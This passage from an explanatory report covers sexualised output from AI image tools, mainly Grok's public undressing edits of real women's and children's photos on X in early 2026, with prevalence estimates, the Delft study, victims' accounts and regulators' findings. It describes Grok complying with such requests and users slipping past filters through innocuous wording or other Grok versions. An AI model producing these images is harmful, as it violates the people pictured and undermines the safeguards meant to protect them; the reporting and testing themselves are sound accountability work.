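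These results are encouraging but do not establish how well the changes worked. Neither outlet compared portraits made from the same photographs before and after the changes. If 16% of a woman's portraits had been topless, as in Heikkilä's pack, a pack of 100 would almost never contain none by chance. But if only 2% had been nude, about 13% of such packs would contain no nudes (0.98^100). By the rule of three, 100 portraits without a nude are compatible with a rate of up to 3% for that woman, and other women's faces might give different results. The tests also do not cover later versions of the product, such as the one described in The Decoder's *Lensa's AI selfie app is back with new "Magic Avatars 2.0"*.

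### Misuse of other people's photographs

Usoltsev was right that users could get Lensa to produce nudes. *Avatars Gone Wild* describes two tests of the app by a TechCrunch reporter. The first used 15 ordinary photos of a well-known actor, and the portraits were harmless. The second added five fake topless pictures of the actor, and 11 of the 100 portraits were topless. This is the best-controlled comparison anyone made with Lensa, because only the five fake pictures changed. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Misogynistic data sets and Magic Avatars* (2022), the app's topless portraits were also more consistent in style than the crude fakes.

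This kind of misuse cannot explain the nudes that Heikkilä, White and others received after submitting clothed photographs, and the two problems need partly different remedies. A woman who receives an unwanted nude of herself can complain, and a company can make such pictures rarer with better data, prompts and filters. Victims of deliberate misuse may not know the pictures exist, and terms of use do little to stop a customer who intends to break them.

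Before the December changes, Usoltsev said that the planned filter would blur nude pictures but let the user decide whether to open or save them. That would protect a woman from an unwelcome picture of herself, but not a person whose photographs somebody else had uploaded.

The *Guardian*'s test does not fit neatly into either group, because Demopoulos used pictures of other people but did not ask for nudity. A customer who bought a pack as a present for a friend could have unintentionally created a non-consensual synthetic intimate image in the same way. Grok's users later got such images by asking for them.

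### Image models since 2022

Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) compares versions 1.4 and 2.1 on a benchmark of 4,703 pictures, using a program that detects exposed body parts.

| Version | Exposed female breasts | Exposed male chests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 295 | 21 |
| 2.1 | 154 | 12 |

Nudity roughly halved, but the detector still found about 13 times as many exposed breasts on women as bare chests on men. The benchmark's prompts tend to produce inappropriate pictures, so these numbers do not measure how often nudity appears in ordinary use. Three methods that suppress nudity after training did better on the same benchmark, with 26 to 83 exposed female breasts detected.

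Sourojit Ghosh, who worked with Caliskan on the comparison of nationalities, doubts that cleaner data would be enough. He told the University of Washington that expecting it to be enough "misses a lot of nuance", because some of the model's associations reflect generations of social habit.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) tested F-Lite, a more recent model whose developers had trained it only on pictures marked as safe, and it still produced some nudity. Either some explicit pictures had been wrongly marked as safe, or the model could put together a naked body from pictures that were each acceptable on their own.

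The same study suggests that the 2022 pattern no longer holds everywhere. Participants rated pictures of women from neutral prompts as less sexualised than those of the other groups. Prompts with negative descriptions led to more sexualised pictures of people of all genders, which a test using only neutral prompts or only pictures of women would have missed.

Differences by race have also persisted. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), 192 people rated 1,440 pictures from four image models, with six ratings for each picture. In pictures from Meta's model and Playground v2.5, Black girls looked older to the raters and wore more revealing clothes than white girls. Some prompts described the girls' looks, so the study did not test only neutral requests, but the prompts for the two groups differed only in race.

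## Grok's sexualised edits of real people's photographs

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Unlike Lensa's customers, Grok's users had asked for such images. Researchers and journalists estimate that Grok posted between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks. These estimates are based on different measures, and none measures how many of the people pictured had consented.

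### How an edit became a public reply

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, compares Grok with older ways of making non-consensual synthetic intimate images, which took four steps.

1. Find a capable tool, usually a "nudifier" app or website, or a specially fine-tuned model.
2. Get a photograph of the person and upload it.
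3. Generate the image in private.
4. Post it somewhere else.

Each step took some effort, and if a user stopped after the third, nobody else saw the picture. On X, the only step is to reply to a photograph, tagging Grok and describing the change. The photograph is already on the site, and Grok posts the edited picture publicly in the same thread.

Users could already make these edits in the spring of 2025, before X added a button on 29 December that opened an editing tool from any picture on the site. According to Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'*, editing took a single click, without the consent of the picture's owner or any notice to them. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. At the end of December Grok also apparently began granting many requests to alter other people's pictures, according to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global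 backlash for generating sexualized images*.

Both the button and Musk's picture seem to have increased the number of images Grok posted, sexual or not. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a total of about 4.6 million for 29 December to 8 January. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted 15,000 to 20,000 images a day in the week before the button appeared, roughly 100,000 a day on 29 and 30 December, and nearly 500,000 a day after that.

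### Warnings from May 2025 onward

In spring 2025, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that X users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women. Maiberg (2025) reported in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* on 6 May that Grok answered in the thread with a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. According to Newcombe, Grok refused to make people entirely nude, dozens of users seemed to be asking for these edits, and the practice had apparently first become popular in Kenya.

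Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reports that after Maiberg's article, Grok began replying to these requests that it could not help. Grok could therefore refuse in May, but by the end of December it was complying on a large scale. xAI has not publicly explained the change. A newer model or the new editing tool may have lacked the safeguard, or the company may have loosened it.

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. That month, child safety and civil society organisations warned the company in a letter that it was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, told Reuters that the signatories had described the generator as essentially "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized" (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods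 X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reports in its brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that requests to undress people increased throughout December. According to the brief, Grok issued an "apology" on 28 December, the day before the button appeared, for sexualising a picture of two girls aged about 12 to 16. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence, since a user can ask for one. xAI's reply to reporters at the time was an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

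These warnings were unusually specific. Maiberg had described the request, the kind of picture it produced and where the picture appeared. A tester could have repeated the request on the new editing tool in a few minutes.

### Counts from the first days of January

Reuters reviewed public requests sent to Grok during a ten-minute period at midday, US Eastern Time, on Friday 2 January. It found 102 attempts to edit photographs so that people appeared in bikinis, most aimed at young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in another seven. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

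A few days later Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

The *New York Times* used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other identified sexual images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women, or 1.8 million if the same share applies to all 4.4 million images. They called this estimate conservative.

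The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the highest estimate, 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children. An earlier report, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), covered 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis.

Converting these results to hourly rates makes them easier to compare.

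| Source | Period | What it counted | Result | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images | Not estimated |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests for a bikini edit | 102 requests, at least 21 fully granted | At least 126 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour | 6,700 |
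| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 4.6 million | 11,400 |

The Reuters figure is about one-fiftieth of Oh's. Reuters counted only the public bikini requests its reporters could find, while Oh started from the images Grok had posted, whatever the wording of the request. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale, and its count is a poor guide to it. But the count is the only one of the five that includes requests Grok did not grant. Grok complied at least partly with 28 of 102 requests, or 27%, so the safeguards or the load on the system may have stopped many requests even at the height of the surge.

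The other three hourly rates are fairly close, and the *New York Times* and the Center differ mostly because of whom they counted. The Center estimated that almost 2 million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is close to the *Times*'s 1.8 million. The Center's remaining images presumably showed mostly men.

Two other samples describe the requests but not how common they were. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,625 requests from 7 January, 72% of which concerned images of women, but the sample includes only abusive requests. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Those posts may have come from threads where abuse was frequent.

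### How the Center reached 3 million

The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted, so each sampled image represents about 231 others. An AI model classified the sample, and the Center scaled up the counts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures. The last column of the table below adds the 95% range for sampling error alone.

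| | Count in sample | Share of sample | Estimate for all images | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The uncertainty in a count of k images from a sample of n is about 1.96 × √(k(1 − k/n)). For the 101 images of children this is nearly 20, so the count could easily have been from 81 to 121. Multiplying by 231 gives the range in the table. The estimate for children is much less certain than the figure 23,338 suggests, but even the bottom of the range is a very large number for 11 days.

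The 3 million estimate has a tiny sampling error, but the classifier's mistakes could affect it much more. The classifier was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives its F1 score as 95%. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged images that are sexualised and recall (R) is the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags. It flagged 12,995 images in the sample, so the true number is 12,995 × P / R.

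If precision and recall are equal, the false positives and the missed images cancel out and the estimate stays at 3 million. If the model caught every sexualised image but also flagged some harmless ones, an F1 of 95% means a precision of 90.5%, and the true total is 2.7 million. If it flagged nothing harmless but missed some sexualised images, the total is 3.3 million. Classification error could therefore shift the estimate by about 300,000 in either direction, ten times as much as sampling error. These figures assume that the score applies to the "sexualised" label and that the model did as well on the sample as it had in the test.

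Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count for a rare category. If the model had wrongly flagged one in every 200 ordinary images as showing a sexualised child, those errors alone would have produced about 100 cases. The Center's researchers therefore checked every image of a child by hand and kept only those of people "clearly under the age of 18". This check removes most false alarms, but it doesn't find children the model missed, and it probably excludes many 16- and 17-year-olds. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing illegal material, which may have excluded some of the worst images. Apart from sampling error, the figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. It also leaves out an estimated 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

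Bouchaud found far fewer in a sample of the same size. A Google model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of these found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's rate, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Bouchaud's data ended on 1 January, before most of the surge, and the two teams used different models and definitions.

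The definition of "sexualised" also limits what can be concluded from the estimate of 3 million images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the full definition, which covers realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, with sexual fluids, or in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". A holiday photograph of someone in a swimsuit would count even if Grok had only replaced the background. The Center did not see the original photographs or the users' requests. It acknowledged that it could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, which originals were already sexualised, or whether the people had agreed.

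*Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, although the Center did not measure consent. The requests that journalists and researchers read leave little doubt that a great many were non-consensual, but nobody has a reliable number.

### The Delft study of February and March

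Fontana and colleagues examined the requests as well as the images, so their study gives better evidence about consent than the January estimates do. X refused their request for data under a European Union law that lets researchers seek access to public posts. They instead had ten accounts visit the page of Grok's replies at random times every day from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and collect the latest conversations. This gave an approximately random sample of Grok's posts.

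The researchers narrowed the sample in stages.

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Grok took part in a public conversation | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| The images were still available for analysis | 50,041 |
| The AI model Qwen3.5 flagged an intimate edit that the user had asked for and Grok had made | 2,643 |
| A human reviewer agreed | 1,526 |
| The user wrote about the person as somebody else | 1,469 |

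The 1,526 confirmed cases are 3.05% of the conversations that the researchers could analyse. In 57 of these cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. Wording is only a rough guide to consent, because a user can pretend to be the person in a photograph, and somebody who writes "her" may have her permission, though this is probably uncommon.

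To check the labels, three of the researchers independently judged 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. Their agreement was substantial, at about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly when an image was missing, when they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, or when they differed on what counts as intimate. Measured against the majority view, the model found more than 98% of both the requests and the cases of compliance, but it also flagged many conversations wrongly. One person then reviewed all 2,643 flagged conversations and rejected 42% of them. The researchers used only one reviewer to limit how many people had to see the material, so the final count depends on that person's judgement.

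The check is less reassuring about missed cases than Fontana and colleagues suggest. Finding 98% of the requests in a sample of this size means missing about one. But conversations the model had not flagged made up only half of the test sample, compared with 95% of the dataset, or about 47,400 conversations. If the model also missed an abusive edit in one of every 100 of those, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be about 4%. One miss in 100 is far too little evidence to justify a correction, but the true rate could well be higher than 3%.

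The unavailable images may also have caused an undercount, because X or the users may have deleted abusive pictures more often than others. This can't change the result very much, since the rate would be 5.8% even if all 1,436 of these conversations had been abusive.

Abusive edits appeared throughout the five weeks. On most days they made up a low single-digit percentage of the image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6%. Of the 839 people who obtained at least one such image, 170 made more than one successful request and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine people accounted for 20%. Suspending the most persistent users would evidently have reduced the abuse, but 669 people had made only one successful request.

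Users most often asked for more revealing clothing (60% of cases), followed by a sexualised outfit (54%) and the removal of clothes (42%). Most did not ask for nudity outright. Some asked Grok to change the person's pose, enlarge parts of the body or make fabric transparent. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two types of request. Swimwear made up only 5%, possibly because X had by then announced a block on such edits.

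Many of these requests look harmless from the text alone. An instruction to transfer a costume from one picture to another contains no sexual words, and whether the result is sexualised depends on the two pictures. A safety filter that checks only the text would miss such a request, and a filter that checks only for nudity would pass many of the resulting images. Fontana and colleagues recommend that a filter examine the whole conversation, including the original photograph, before Grok posts anything.

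### Whom users targeted

In 86% of the Delft cases, the user targeted a single person. Of all the people in the images, 81% presented as feminine and 19% as masculine. These figures are fairly dependable, because two annotators who checked Qwen3.5's labels found the number of people correct 96% of the time and gender presentation correct 99.5% of the time.

The model also classed 25% of the people as content creators, 24% as celebrities, 23% as private individuals, 6% as makers of adult content and 5% as politicians, with the rest in other roles. But it was right only 52% of the time, and the human annotators often disagreed too, especially about whether someone was a private individual or a small-scale content creator. Fontana and colleagues think the share of private individuals is probably an underestimate. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary people were among the targets, but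 not the exact percentages.

Among the people the model identified, the two most frequent each appeared in only 28 conversations, so the abuse was not concentrated on a few celebrities. Those identified included actors from India, politicians from several countries and Elon Musk. This is consistent with Bouchaud's earlier report, in which recognisable public figures appeared in only 6% of all Grok's images.

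In most of Bouchaud's examples involving children, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for an innocent edit, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests, which Grok carried out.

### Why 3% cannot be compared with 65%

The Center's 65% and the Delft rate of 3% don't reliably show a fall, because the two studies measured different things. The Center counted any realistic picture of a person in revealing clothes. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok had produced one. Many pictures in the Center's 65% would not have met that test, but nobody knows how many.

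The Delft data also cover a different period, starting more than a month after X limited Grok's image tools to paying users and announced a block on revealing edits of real people. The researchers have no data of their own from before these restrictions, so they present their result as a rate for the period afterwards and do not claim that abuse rose or fell.

AI Forensics, where Bouchaud works, provides a better comparison because it measured the same thing twice. The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. This is good evidence of a large drop on X, but it does not show which measure caused the drop, because the users had changed too. Accounts with paid verification made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

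A rate also doesn't measure the number of victims. In late August 2025, Grok was replying to about 4.4 million posts a week, based on Mei and colleagues' figures. If that was still true in March 2026, and if 2.5% of its conversations produced an image, as in the Delft sample, then 3% of those would be roughly 3,400 abusive cases a week, or 20 an hour. The March volume is a guess, so the estimate could be off by a factor of several. The estimate is far below January's thousands an hour, but it would mean that Grok was still regularly producing such images two months after the restrictions.

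None of these counts covers Grok's separate app and website, where users can generate images in private. On 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) described sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that members of a dark web forum claimed to have made with Grok Imagine. The foundation, a British charity that identifies illegal images of children, judged them criminal under UK law. It had found nothing comparable from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The counts of public images therefore probably miss the most extreme material.

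### Harm to the people in the pictures

On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters she had assumed it would refuse. Nearly naked images of her soon circulated on X, and when she protested there, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones. She described wanting to hide and feeling "shame for a body that is not even mine".

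Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, first noticed in December that people had used Grok to alter photographs of her in gym clothes and a bikini. The early edits changed only her hair or makeup, but later ones were sexual, and one made her look pregnant. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she said in AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026). Grok refused one request to place her in a scene of sexual violence, but it made other sexual edits without her consent.

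Users had done the same to Evie Smith, a 21-year-old British photographer, months before the editing button existed. She decided to deal with it alone, partly because of an earlier experience with the police. She told LADbible that when she reported rape and death threats some years before, they told her the account was anonymous.

These women all learned of the pictures because Grok posted them in public. Bouchaud told AFP that public posting carries a higher risk of direct harassment than private nudifier apps. Most of Grok's replies have a small audience, but that is little comfort to a woman who sees the picture herself and may know the other viewers. Public posts also attract imitators, as Yukari found. They do at least let victims see what has happened and keep a record of it.

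Other cases involve private images and remain allegations. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers, one of whom says that abusers turned her school photographs into sexual images. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports a survivor's allegation that Grok used photographs of her to make new illegal images.

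Research on similar abuse supports the women's accounts. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing sexual images of someone without consent. Beyond immediate distress, the harm included broken relationships, isolation and a sense of threat to their whole existence. The interviews predate Grok and were not limited to AI-made images, so they can't show how often an edit like Yukari's has such effects. No study has yet followed a representative group of people whose photographs Grok altered.

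How the harm varies with the picture is also uncertain. In a US survey that Fontana and colleagues cite, people strongly opposed making and sharing AI-generated intimate images, especially ones that showed sexual acts. Some people may therefore see a bikini edit as minor, but AI Forensics argues that nudity is the wrong test. It gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which none of the January estimates would have counted. The estimates also would not distinguish a joke between friends from a case reported by Indicator, in which a user had Grok edit a photograph of Renée Good, whom an immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis, to put her body in a bikini.

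Pictures of victims may also stay online for a long time. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported AI-made nude images to X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. Holyrood notes that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on 15 January. According to Engadget, anyone with the direct link could still open an image after X had taken down the post.

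## How X, regulators and courts responded to the Grok images

X restricted Grok's image tools in stages from 8 January 2026, but users could often avoid a restriction by switching to another version of Grok. Three Southeast Asian countries blocked the chatbot for 5 to 22 days. In June Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law. The main British and European inquiries into X were still open in early December.

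### Three rounds of restrictions

People can make pictures with Grok in three places: the @Grok account on X, which xAI runs and which replies in public when tagged; a private chatbot inside X; and the separate Grok app and website. The edit button that X added in December opened the Grok website, and users could then post the result on X. Most restrictions applied to only some of these versions.

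| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only X's paying subscribers could get pictures from @Grok | Requests by subscribers; the edit button, app and website for everyone |
| 14 January | No edits by @Grok of real people in revealing clothing; no new bikini or underwear pictures of real people on X in countries where they are illegal | In practice, the app and website |
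| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine in the app and on the website | Requests by subscribers; a limited number of pictures for free users in ordinary chats |

xAI required a subscription to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. A paying user is easier to identify and ban, but payment does not change what Grok will draw. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, noted that subscribers could still undress people on request, and that the website was making extremely graphic pictures for free.

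xAI later claimed that on 8 January it had also stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. The claim appears in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). If that block had worked, X would hardly have needed to announce much the same ban six days later.

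The ban of 14 January covered subscribers too. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had applied the same measures to the app and website that day. But on 15 January Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the app and website still made photorealistic nudes of real people, even in the UK. Diciu reports that *Guardian* journalists turned photographs of clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, then posted the clips on X and saw no sign of moderation. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit pictures through the button.

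On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 Grok conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). Grok's "spicy mode" allowed adult content, so this result does not show how many of the pictures showed real people. When Desmarais's outlet asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, it declined.

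### Reuters' tests with its own reporters

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK ran the most informative retest, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other in clothes, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In invented stories, they told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and often that the person was shy or had survived abuse.

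| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 requests that Grok fulfilled, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok fulfilled a smaller share of requests in the second batch, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few requests a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Of the 24 requests it did not fulfill, Grok called only seven inappropriate. In others it gave an error message, did not answer, or produced a picture of somebody else.

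ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. Grok's public account had by then stopped posting sexualised images on the earlier scale, so the January restrictions had an effect on X itself.

Reporters continued to find gaps in Grok's restrictions. The Verge found that Grok would still undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). xAI may have adjusted its filters mainly in response to complaints, most of which concerned women. NewsX reports that in April, after the limits on the app and website took effect, NBC News found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images that users had posted on X in the previous month. On 11 June Wired reported that Grok was still generating and hosting sexualised fakes, including images of famous women.

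X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X did not give the number of violations before or after, so the claim is of little use for estimating how much abuse continued. xAI supplied no figures for the app and website.

### What X and Musk said

Musk first responded on 2 January by laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety team repeated this position and did not apologise for Grok's behaviour, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). After British prime minister Keir Starmer raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

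On 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation reported sexual images of girls that forum members said they had made with Grok. Six days later Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got past the safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. Some users certainly did, but the Reuters reporters had not disguised their requests and had told Grok that the person pictured objected.

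### Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January under its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove tools that had raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X said it had added safety measures. Indonesia let the service resume on 1 February.

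X announced its ban on revealing edits four days after Indonesia blocked Grok, so the blocks may have hastened the ban. But the UK and California opened investigations the same week, and nobody outside the company can tell which pressure mattered most. The undertakings did not fix Grok everywhere, as Reuters' second batch of tests showed after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. Reuters ran those tests in the US and UK, so Grok may have behaved better in Southeast Asia, where X could apply separate restrictions.

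### What X and xAI had assessed before release

The Canadian findings give the most detailed public account of the companies' preparations. X and xAI had written privacy impact assessments, which review how a product could affect people's privacy, but the assessments did not keep up with changes to the product.

| Change to Grok's image tools | Assessment |
|---|---|
| December 2024: a new image model, Aurora | X assessed it |
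| March to April 2025: @Grok begins to make, then edit, pictures in public threads | xAI did no separate assessment |
| July 2025: Grok Imagine replaces Aurora and keeps faces closer to the original | X added it to its assessment in March 2026 |
| 23–24 December 2025: edit button on X | The findings mention no separate assessment |

The companies say the edit button launched several days before 29 December, the date some other accounts give. If the companies are right, the button had been in use for about a week before the number of images rose most sharply on 31 December. Musk's bikini picture and users copying one another would then explain more of the surge than the button's launch.

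xAI argued that @Grok needed no assessment of its own because it only gave users another way to do two existing things, generating a picture and posting it. The commissioner disagreed, since @Grok showed its pictures to everyone who could see the thread. Most of the reported abuse also took place through that account.

xAI had assessed Grok in general, and had foreseen that people might use it to make realistic pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised fakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One of its precautions was to limit requests from people who had not logged in, so that a persistent abuser would need an account that xAI could ban. That might deter a few isolated people. According to the commissioner, xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make such images if the safeguards were too weak.

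The safeguards included filters for particular words, such as "child", and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A fingerprint list can identify copies of those images but not an image Grok has just made. A request about an adult woman may also contain none of the filtered words.

X said it had done a security assessment when it added Grok to its platform. The findings do not mention any pre-release test of how often Grok complied with requests to undress people. Understaffing may have been part of the problem. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

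The companies began their crisis response on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures. X later wrote in its revised assessment that its procedure for handling incidents had proved effective in the episode. The commissioner found the response insufficient and too slow.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner therefore classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for new powers to impose fines and make binding orders.

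### The other inquiries

| Inquiry | Started in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator, on X | 12 January | Open, with no provisional findings announced |
| California's attorney general, on xAI | 14 January | No known outcome |
| European Commission, on X | 26 January | Open |
| UK Information Commissioner, on X and xAI | 3 February | No known findings |
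| Irish data protection regulator, on X | February | No known findings |
| Paris prosecutors, on X | Already under way; since widened to sexual fakes | No known charges over the images |

Ofcom (2026) called X's ban of 14 January "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. In February it announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

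On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include preventing intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content. It made no finding on that part and may return to it.

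If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before it decides. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that argument, which resembles the Canadian complaint about @Grok.

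Ireland's data protection inquiry also concerns what X did beforehand. It covers whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built privacy into the product and carried out any impact assessment the law required.

Prosecutors and Europol searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. The case had started with alleged manipulation of X's algorithm and fraudulent data extraction. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said absences would not stop the investigation.

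### Is the user or the developer responsible?

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. On this view, Grok is a tool, and the user decides to use somebody's photograph. The companies also argued that because people used Grok for personal and artistic purposes, Canadian privacy law did not require consent from the person pictured.

The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and collected the photographs in the course of business, and were therefore accountable for the result. The companies had admitted they had no process for checking consent. The commissioner accepted that such checks might be impractical on a general social network, but held that companies cannot use a difficulty they created as an excuse. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the decision to mean that AI developers may have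 to answer for foreseeable misuse.

xAI's own description of @Grok also weakens the comparison with a tool. It told the commissioner that the account was in many ways like any other user account on X. The user asked for the picture, but xAI's model drew it and xAI's account posted it.

The lawyer James Broomhall told Reuters that in the UK, a user who creates such an image can be prosecuted, and a company that polices its service badly can also be fined. He thought xAI itself might be criminally liable if prosecutors could prove it had deliberately set up Grok to make these images. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

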